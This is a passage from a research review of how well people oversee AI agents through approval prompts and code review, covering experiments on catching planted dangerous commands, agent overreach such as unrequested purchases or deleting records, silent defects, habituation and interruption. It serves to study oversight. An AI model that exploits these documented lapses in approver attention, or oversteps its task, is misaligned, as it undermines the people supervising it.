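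In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change before the review began. Reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear thought authors might have found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author described. After reading 300 of these reviews, it settled on the first explanation, citing cases where reviewers disputed the notes or looked elsewhere in the code. Those cases are some evidence, but SmartBear can't rule out the second explanation without a count of the defects left in the code. Approvers who read an agent's description above its command may likewise check only that the two match, and the agent may not have checked its own work while writing the description.

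Kemerer and Paulk provide the better evidence that speed matters. They measured the share of defects each review found, so a review doesn't automatically count as poor because the program had few defects. They also had several programs from each developer, so they could adjust for ability, and slower reviews still found more. But the programmers chose their own pace, and those who found more defects had more to write down, which could itself have slowed them. The study therefore supports 200 lines an hour as a pace at which people do fairly well, but it doesn't establish how much a hurried reviewer would gain by slowing down.

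Paulk found that professional teams may hold reviews consistently and still go through the code faster than recommended.

### People checking an agent's code

In all of these studies, people checked code written by people. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check code that an AI agent appeared to have just written for them. The researchers had planted the defects, so they knew the total and could measure the share that people found.

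Most participants rated their skill in Python, the programming language used, as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks for a fictional gym. A task went like this:

1. The participant read a brief listing the requirements, with an example, and asked the agent to write the function.
2. The agent put its code directly into the file.
3. The participant could read the code, change it, run it on inputs of their own, or question the agent.
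4. The participant ran a set of automatic checks, which had to pass before they could hand in the work. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had an obvious defect that made the checks fail in another two, and had a *silent defect* in the last two, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. With 36 participants there should have been 72 silent defects, and the researchers had usable results for 71. Participants found and fixed 28 of those 71, or 39%.

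The average hides a wide spread:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member's later classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Order the waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
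| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

The defect that 11 of 12 people missed was a single extra character, `<=` where the code needed `<`. The six defects varied so much in difficulty that the 39% figure applies only to this set. A different six could have given 20% or 60%.

Participants seldom failed for lack of effort. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and recordings to find where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory checks, often with something generic such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 the participant produced output that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the participant looked at the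 output but didn't realise what it meant. In the other 30, the participant understood it, and 26 of those cases ended with the defect fixed. Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways.

In the refund task, generic checks such as rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would normally reveal nothing. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero and in the faulty program it wasn't. Testing could therefore help only if the participant thought to include a refund.

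Confidence did not predict whether participants caught a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 after a catch and 4.12 after a miss. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% of silent defects fixed by beginners to 39% by intermediate programmers and 57% by advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

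Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. About nine in ten had already done some extra checking in the first round, so they didn't check more often in the second, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, said that failing a task suggested there was a trap in the questions. Practice with the setup may also have helped.

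Participants also seemed more attentive after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive. Across all tasks, the fix rate was about the same before participants had seen an obvious failure (39%) as after (40%).

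Participants missed about half the defects, even though four of every six tasks contained one and they had good reason to expect defects by the second round. That is a far higher base rate than an approver would meet in ordinary use. But the exercises were short and had nothing at stake, and some participants said they would have checked important work more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants distrusted or rewrote correct code, so the false refusal rate is unknown.

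### Time and suspicion

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The association held when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the round, the position of the task and each person doing several tasks. It does not establish that five more minutes would have turned many of the misses into catches.

Participants who found a defect spent some of the extra five minutes repairing it. The clock ran until they finished the task, so their times include correcting the defect, often by asking the agent again, and testing the result. Participants who missed the defect didn't have this extra work. Because the repair time came after the catch, it can't have caused it.

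Reviewers can also spend time checking because they already suspect a problem. One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags never tested whether capital letters mattered, wrote a test for it, and saw the program fail. Someone without that suspicion might have used the same time to run the example again.

Porter and colleagues faced the same problem at Lucent, where reviewers prepared for as long as they thought necessary. The correlation between preparation time and defects found was only 0.26, so preparation time accounted for about 7% of the variation. The researchers left preparation time out of their model because long preparation could be a result of finding defects as well as a cause.

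Effort does seem to have helped participants catch defects. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their own checking almost a full point higher on the five-point scale for the task where they caught it. Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. This is consistent with stopping to read and think, though they may have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to make a correction.

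To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign reading time at random, and none of these studies did. The measurements do support a minimum viewing time, because a person can't check a line they haven't had time to read. Very short viewing times therefore rule out a careful check, but long ones don't guarantee it. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the overlapping classes, compared with 6.1 on the refunds, and one in 12 found the extra character.

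## How often do people catch harmful agent actions in experiments?

People who answer approval prompts are usually trying to get something else done, unlike code reviewers. In two experiments published in August 2026, researchers planted harmful requests among an agent's approval prompts, and the catch rates were 14% and 60%.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

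Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance could move the figure by only about two points either way. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed. The other counts follow from these:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
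| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to refuse the commands that the check missed.

The catch rate was also lower later in a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

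The experiment recorded what testers approved, which may differ from what they noticed. A tester could have recognised the command and still approved it because the environment was disposable and belonged to somebody else. Knowing about the evaluation could have made testers more careful, or more willing to assume that any command was part of the exercise. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether a careful seventh of them would keep catching dangerous commands while the rest kept approving them, or whether all of them pay attention a seventh of the time.

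Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for the testers or for the check on the same sessions. The nearest substitute is from real use, where people refuse 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests. (That 97% approval rate is higher than the 93% in the company's earlier post.) If the testers refused ordinary prompts at the same 3% rate, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. An approver who refuses 5% of dangerous requests and 3% of ordinary ones barely distinguishes between them.

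The company published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own check as the default. Readers therefore have reason to want the commands and the false refusals published too, but the difference between 14% and 89% is too large for a few debatable commands to explain.

### Eighteen requests on a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who earned $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. They supervised a simulated assistant that sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans afterwards. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

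The prompts were far easier to read than a shell command. Each described the action in plain words, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", and showed the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw the tool's technical name only if they opened a pop-up.

Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreach requests, so their catch rate was 60%. They allowed 94% of the required actions, so their false refusal rate was about 6%. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision.

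In the second design, a model had judged the actions beforehand. Eight of the required actions ran automatically, and the 44 participants decided on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began, and a prompt appeared only when their rules called for one. The table gives the share of people who refused each overreach action when asked:

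| Overreach action | Every action needs approval | A model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |
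| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
| All seven | 60% | 54% | 33% |

The airport call was an outlier, and without it the catch rate in the first design would be 68%. Most people probably saw nothing wrong with confirming a flight. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Somebody who approves travel insurance may want it, so some of the 96 approvals were probably not misses.

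The questions participants answered beforehand probably raised the catch rate. Before the simulated day began, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five described an assistant doing something the user hadn't asked for: buying an optional extra, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages. Six of the seven overreach actions closely matched those descriptions, so participants had just been thinking about that kind of behaviour when they judged them. The seventh, the airport call, didn't closely match any of them, but its harmlessness may by itself explain the approvals.

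The model's screening raised the share of overreaching requests from 7 of 18 in the first design to 7 of 10 in the second. Participants in the second design also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8, but their catch rate was no higher, at 54%. The extra time may not reflect extra care, because the remaining prompts were presumably the ones that needed more thought. False refusals were more common among these prompts, with participants refusing about 15 of the 132 required actions that reached them, or 11%.

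### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

In the third design, people set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could allow the actions, forbid them, or require the agent to ask first. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

These participants stopped 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40%. Their rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the first design after adjustment for the action and presentation order (95% interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point difference from the second design was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but choosing the rules took about half a minute, and total time was not reliably lower.

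Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". A rule of that kind leaves the decision for later, and the overreach mostly came back to them as prompts:

| What the rule did | Overreach actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | All blocked |
| Allow | 15 | All ran |
| Ask | 199 | 133 approved, 66 refused |

The "ask" rules explain why this design offered little more protection than ordinary approval, but not why it offered less. People refused 33% of those 199 prompts. Had they refused 60%, as in the first design, about 150 of the 245 actions would have been stopped, or 61%.

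Some of the drop in refusals could come from stricter participants receiving fewer prompts. Ten people, for example, banned access to private data outright, so they never had to answer those requests. But the 97 stopped actions include everything the bans blocked, and that total is still much lower than in the first design. Recruitment doesn't explain the drop either. Nineteen of the 35 joined in a later round that assigned everyone to standing rules, but the gap was 25 points among the 94 people recruited before then.

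Yan's experiment can't identify the cause. Perhaps people who had just set up protections felt they had already made the important decisions. Many of the approvals also contradicted what participants had said earlier. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests they were prompted about after answering "never" to the matching question before the task. They could have changed their minds when they saw the specific request, but it is hard to treat all 24 approvals as settled preferences. Reported feelings of control did not reliably differ between the standing rules and the other two designs.

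### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied harm that came from the websites an agent was using. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a consent box that is already ticked or a button that makes an optional account look compulsory. The researchers built 16 sites modelled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

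Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work beside a text account of its steps. They could pause the recording. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. The 85% is not a catch rate, because Operator deserves much of the credit. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns unaided and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the ones that resemble an approval prompt:

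| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 46% | 82% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised or played down | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration presented as required | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors averaged 54% across these five, close to Yan's figures, though each rate comes from only about a dozen people. Supervisors did worst where the manipulation looked like ordinary web practice. One participant remarked that some sites do require a login before you can post.

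Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't identified. This is a sensible way to supervise, but it would also stop legitimate purchases. The experiment couldn't measure how often, because every site contained a dark pattern.

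Supervisors also noticed dark patterns less often, reporting no awareness of them in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product that Operator picked and missed how the page presented the others.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of overseeing a browser agent in a live-web study with 48 people. The choice of strategy affected how often problematic actions arose more reliably than whether people corrected them once they were visible. Plan-based strategies, for instance, led to fewer problematic actions without an equally strong gain in successful interventions. People intervened when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, not simply because the controls were available.

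### When spotting threats is the whole task

A browser game gives some idea of how well people can spot harmful commands when they have nothing else to attend to. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, and others send the user's access keys to a stranger's server. The data cover more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per one-minute game, which leaves roughly six seconds for each.

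Players of a game about spotting dangerous agent commands missed one threat in three on average, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which two thirds of players approved even though the malicious script it would run was printed above the prompt. Players missed this many threats despite having chosen to look for them and being able to learn the commands by playing repeatedly. Many presumably came from the programmers' news site Hacker News, where the game had attracted attention.

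### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Experiment | Approvers | Harmful share | Visibility of the harm | At stake | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | Clearly dangerous command | Test environment | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | 39% | Stated in plain words | Simulated day | 60% |
| Yan, model first | 44 people outside software | 70% of prompts | Stated in plain words | Simulated day | 54% |
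| Yan, standing rules | 35 people outside software | 52% of prompts | Stated in plain words | Simulated day | 33% when asked |
| Tang and colleagues, five tasks | 22 adults | Every site | On the page, often disguised | Fictional personal data | 54% |
| scalex.dev | Players of an online game | Frequent | In the command or the text above it | A score | About 67% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who code | Silent defect in 2 of 6 tasks | Found by close reading or testing | Short exercise | 39% |

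How visible the harm was does not explain the order of the catch rates. The testers in the coding sessions had the lowest rate, even though the command they faced was chosen because it was clearly dangerous. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied faced defects that passed every supplied check, yet their catch rate was nearly three times as high.

Within a single experiment, visibility matters a great deal, but the approver must also recognise the harm, which may not happen even when the full text is on the screen. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) compared replies that people drafted themselves with replies by an AI agent. People's own drafts often gave away less private information, yet 48% of participants preferred an agent reply that leaked more or thought it equally good. Accepting those choices would have raised the leakage from 15.7% to between 38%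 and 55%, depending on how one counts the people who liked both.

The approvers' tasks at the time are a better explanation. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. The game consisted only of such decisions. The paid testers had coding work to do and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. The people using Operator fall somewhere in between, since they were only watching but believed they were watching it shop or sign up for something.

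The approvers also had different reasons to expect harmful requests. In Yan's first design, every participant answered questions about overreach and then saw an overreach request within the first six actions. A tester in a coding session could go through dozens of harmless prompts before the single dangerous one. Rare targets are generally easier to miss, but not in proportion to their rarity. Raising the harmful share of prompts from 39% to 70% had no measurable effect on Yan's participants, so frequency may matter mainly when harmful requests are so rare that people have stopped expecting them.

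Participants in these experiments had nothing real to lose. This may have lowered all the catch rates, but it can't explain the differences between experiments. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. One said that people stop caring which commands the AI issues as long as the end goal is achieved.

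The experiments differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the 46-point gap between 14% and 60%. Some of the gap may also come from the shell command itself. The post calls the testers professional but doesn't report how well they could read shell commands.

### The setting closest to daily use

The experiment with the paid testers most closely matches the experience of using a coding agent. It used a coding agent's prompts, the prompts interrupted other work, and harmful ones were rare. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions. Hossain and colleagues showed four different approval screens to 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Neither experiment could have detected a decline in performance that appears after 50 decisions.

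Refusal rates support the same conclusion. In Yan's first design, people refused about 27% of all requests, counting both overreach and required actions. Claude Code users refuse 3%. They should refuse less, since most of their prompts are surely harmless, but 3% is only half the rate at which Yan's participants refused actions that the task required. Daily users of a coding agent are evidently applying a much looser standard or reading less.

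Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures show that harmful actions get past manual approval in practice, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate because nobody counted the harmful requests that users refused. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in the manually approved sessions, because by June about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.

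Daily use differs from the testers' sessions in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. Developers working on their own project have something to lose and know what they asked for, which should help them catch a request like deleting the wrong branches. But they also see prompts for months instead of one session, and real overreach seldom looks as alarming as a command picked for being clearly dangerous. For routine prompts in a long coding session, the best available estimate is a catch rate between 5% and 17% when the harm is visible in the command. An assistant that interrupts occasionally, with a plain sentence about a purchase or a message, is closer to Yan's experiment, except that Yan's participants had just spent a few minutes answering questions about assistants that overstep.

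## What do repetition and workload do to scrutiny?

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% late in one. Three known limits of human attention could have contributed to the drop. People pay less attention to a message they have seen many times, they overlook things that rarely occur, and they judge a message less well when it interrupts something else. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied each limit separately, mostly with security warnings and search tasks.

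### Habituation

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked it over days and weeks in two experiments. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, interspersed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings varied in design. Each picture appeared for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was.

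On the first day, people averaged 9.1 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per picture. By the fifth day they averaged 7.35, a fall of 19%. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about a quarter of a fixation, or roughly 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight, the count recovered by 0.37, about half of that loss, so the losses accumulated over the week. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the experiment, describes a dramatic drop in attention by the second showing.

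The drop of a fifth in fixations was modest, but these participants had to look at every warning in order to rate it. The second experiment measured decisions by having 102 students install and rank three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Some apps requested permission to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. The researchers told the students never to install these apps, made them pass a quiz on the list of forbidden permissions, and warned that they could lose their course credit if they recommended too many such apps.

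At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose permission screen always looked the same refused 55%. Neither the number of requests nor the rarity of risky ones explains the fall, because these students had seen fewer than five screens a day and more than a third of the screens listed a risky permission. After a day or more without the screens, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about twice as high.

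People who are used to a message may also fail to notice that its text has changed. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues review, participants answered the same dialog repeatedly, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) point out in *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* that everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much the repetition mattered. Their follow-up varied how often people saw the dialog, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed the change by about two-thirds.

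Habituation can affect even a warning that a person has never seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which participants got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security, then saw a single security warning. They paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, especially if it looked like the notification. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance, not to tiredness. A later paper with the same main title (2025) adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study of the effect. Coding agents seem likely to produce this effect, because a request to delete a database appears in the same kind of dialog as a request to run the tests.

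### Rare targets

In a visual search task, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people who show this effect. When researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, the mammogram readers missed 30% of the cancers, as *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports.

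One reason is that people need more evidence to say something is wrong when problems are rare. Suppose a suspicious detail, such as an unfamiliar web address in a command, appears in 80% of harmful requests and 4% of legitimate ones. If half of all requests are harmful, about 95% of the requests with that detail are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, then 1,000 requests include 8 harmful ones with the detail and about 40 legitimate ones, so about 17% of the requests with the detail are harmful. An approver who only wants to be right as often as possible should refuse a request with the detail in the first case and allow it in the second, even though the previews are identical.

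The costs of the two mistakes matter too. An approver should refuse when

*L* × *b* / (1 − *b*) > *F* / *M*

Here *b* is the base rate of harmful requests, and *L* is how many times more likely a harmful request is to produce this preview than a legitimate one is. *F* and *M* are the harms done by a false refusal and a miss. In the example, *L* is 20, so at a base rate of 1%, refusing is worthwhile if a miss does at least five times as much harm as a false refusal. A leaked password easily does more harm than that, so the rarity of harmful requests would not by itself justify letting this one through.

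When targets are rare, people report a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They appear to demand more evidence before answering "present" and to give up sooner when they find nothing.

Lapses of attention may matter even more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on missed targets. The evidence is partly indirect because the researchers could control how often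 the T appeared, but not whether people's minds wandered. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to answer that there was no target, so a pause before an approval doesn't prove that the approver was reading.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Harmful agent actions also come in many kinds, so even if one request in 100 were harmful, only one in several thousand might be an upload of access keys.

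Hurry is probably not the main reason people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

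These miss rates don't apply directly to approval prompts, because reading a command is a different task from finding a shape. But harmful requests are probably rarer in ordinary agent use than targets were in most of these experiments, so rarity could well make approvers miss more of them too.

### Prompts that interrupt other work

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, measured what happens when a warning arrives at a bad moment. They taught 24 people which permissions were malicious and tested them until they got every one right. In the experiment itself, each participant saw 18 permission warnings under each of three conditions and had about seven seconds to accept or reject each one:

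| When the warning appeared | Warnings disregarded |
|---|---|
| With no other task | 7.4% |
| Just after recalling a seven-digit code | 8.8% |
| While holding the code in memory | 22.9% |

The people, the warnings and the time allowed were the same, so the difference comes from having to remember seven digits. Brain scans fit this explanation, since activity in a region involved in recalling facts was lower during the interruption, and the people with the largest drops also had the largest increases in disregarded warnings. A programmer who is working through a bug when the prompt appears probably has more to keep in mind than seven digits.

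Waiting for a pause avoided nearly all of the damage. The researchers then tested this with 856 people who were watching and describing a short video online. At some point, Chrome asked for permission to remove unwanted software. When the message appeared while a page was loading, 22% of people ignored it, compared with 44% just after the video, 78% while they were typing and 87% while they were copying a code they needed to get paid. People could leave the Chrome message on the screen, so these percentages would be too high for a prompt that stops the agent until someone answers. But among those who did answer, people interrupted mid-task moved the mouse faster and more directly to a button, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less thought.

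An approval prompt appears when the agent reaches the action, whatever the approver is doing. This is a natural pause for someone waiting for the agent, but it interrupts someone who has moved on to other work or is supervising several agents. Someone supervising several agents may also have to remember which task the request belongs to. Jenkins and colleagues did not test prompts from several sources at once, so the added effect is unknown.

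The number of prompts is a burden in itself. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. Two hundred prompts at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, longer than the 60 to 90 minutes SmartBear advises for a code review.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic has published several figures on how people respond to Claude Code's prompts:

| Measure | Share |
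|---|---|
| Prompts approved, as reported in March 2026 | 93% |
| Prompts approved, as reported in August 2026 | 97% |
| Active terminal users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had switched prompts off at least once, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% |

Refusals more than halved between the two reports, from 7% to 3%. Approvers may have become less attentive, the agents may have made fewer bad requests, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Users who switch prompts off no longer count toward the approval rate.

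The rules are clearer evidence that people are giving up on individual decisions. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run any Python program and so do almost anything a shell command can do. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly half of active users have effectively approved everything in advance, or only of those who wrote a rule, in which case about a quarter have. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The 62% is harder to interpret, because it includes people who only chose "don't ask again" for something as narrow as the project's tests. In its March post, Anthropic said many users set up the broad rules for convenience.

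Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked practitioners when they stop reading. They interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
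| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The interviewees' reasons resemble the mechanisms in the experiments. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third described reading nothing with three hours left before a deadline. A fourth said it is impossible to tell what sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task) are doing when they work at the same time.

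The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers suspect that more than a third have become less careful. On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so they may care more about permissions than most users.

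Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals and starts to answer for the user is relying on poor evidence. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the same answer next time.

### Could approving nearly everything be sensible?

Claude Code's users may approve 97% of prompts because at least 97% of the requests should be approved. Careful reading also takes time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 30 more seconds of reading would raise the catch rate from 10% to 60%. The approver would have to spend those extra seconds on 2,000 prompts, nearly 17 hours in total, to stop one more harmful action on average. That would be worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a production database, but not the overwriting of a scratch file. A sensible approver would therefore skim the requests that can do little damage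 and read the rest carefully.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners reported checking requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. People can also postpone the check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched agents at work and put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for file edits, which a programmer can usually undo, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

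If people were only economising in this way, their refusals would depend on how likely and how serious the harm was, not on what the request looked like. In the app experiment by Vance and colleagues, the permission screen kept changing its appearance for 47 of the 102 students. They had the same instructions and mix of apps as the others, and both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the changing screen still refused 76%, compared with 55% for those whose screen never changed. A calculation about risk can't explain this 21-point gap, because both groups faced the same risk.

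All the apps were safe, so students who installed a risky one saw nothing bad happen and may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. This could account for some of the 11-point fall among the students with the changing screen. The analysis also covers only the risky apps. If the changing screen made students refuse more apps of every kind, part of the gap would reflect general caution rather than better reading.

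The results of the interruption experiment are also hard to explain purely as people saving effort. Participants disregarded more than twice as many warnings while holding a code in memory, although the permissions were no less malicious. They may have sensibly put remembering the code first, but that doesn't mean they judged the warnings harmless.

Incentives have some effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets when targets carried different rewards. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency influenced the search more.

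The two explanations are partly compatible. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as an automatic response rather than wilful carelessness. One of the researchers, the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan, said it isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything (Temple University, 2017). Ignoring familiar things saves effort and usually does no harm, but a dangerous command in a standard dialog also looks familiar, so it can be ignored too.

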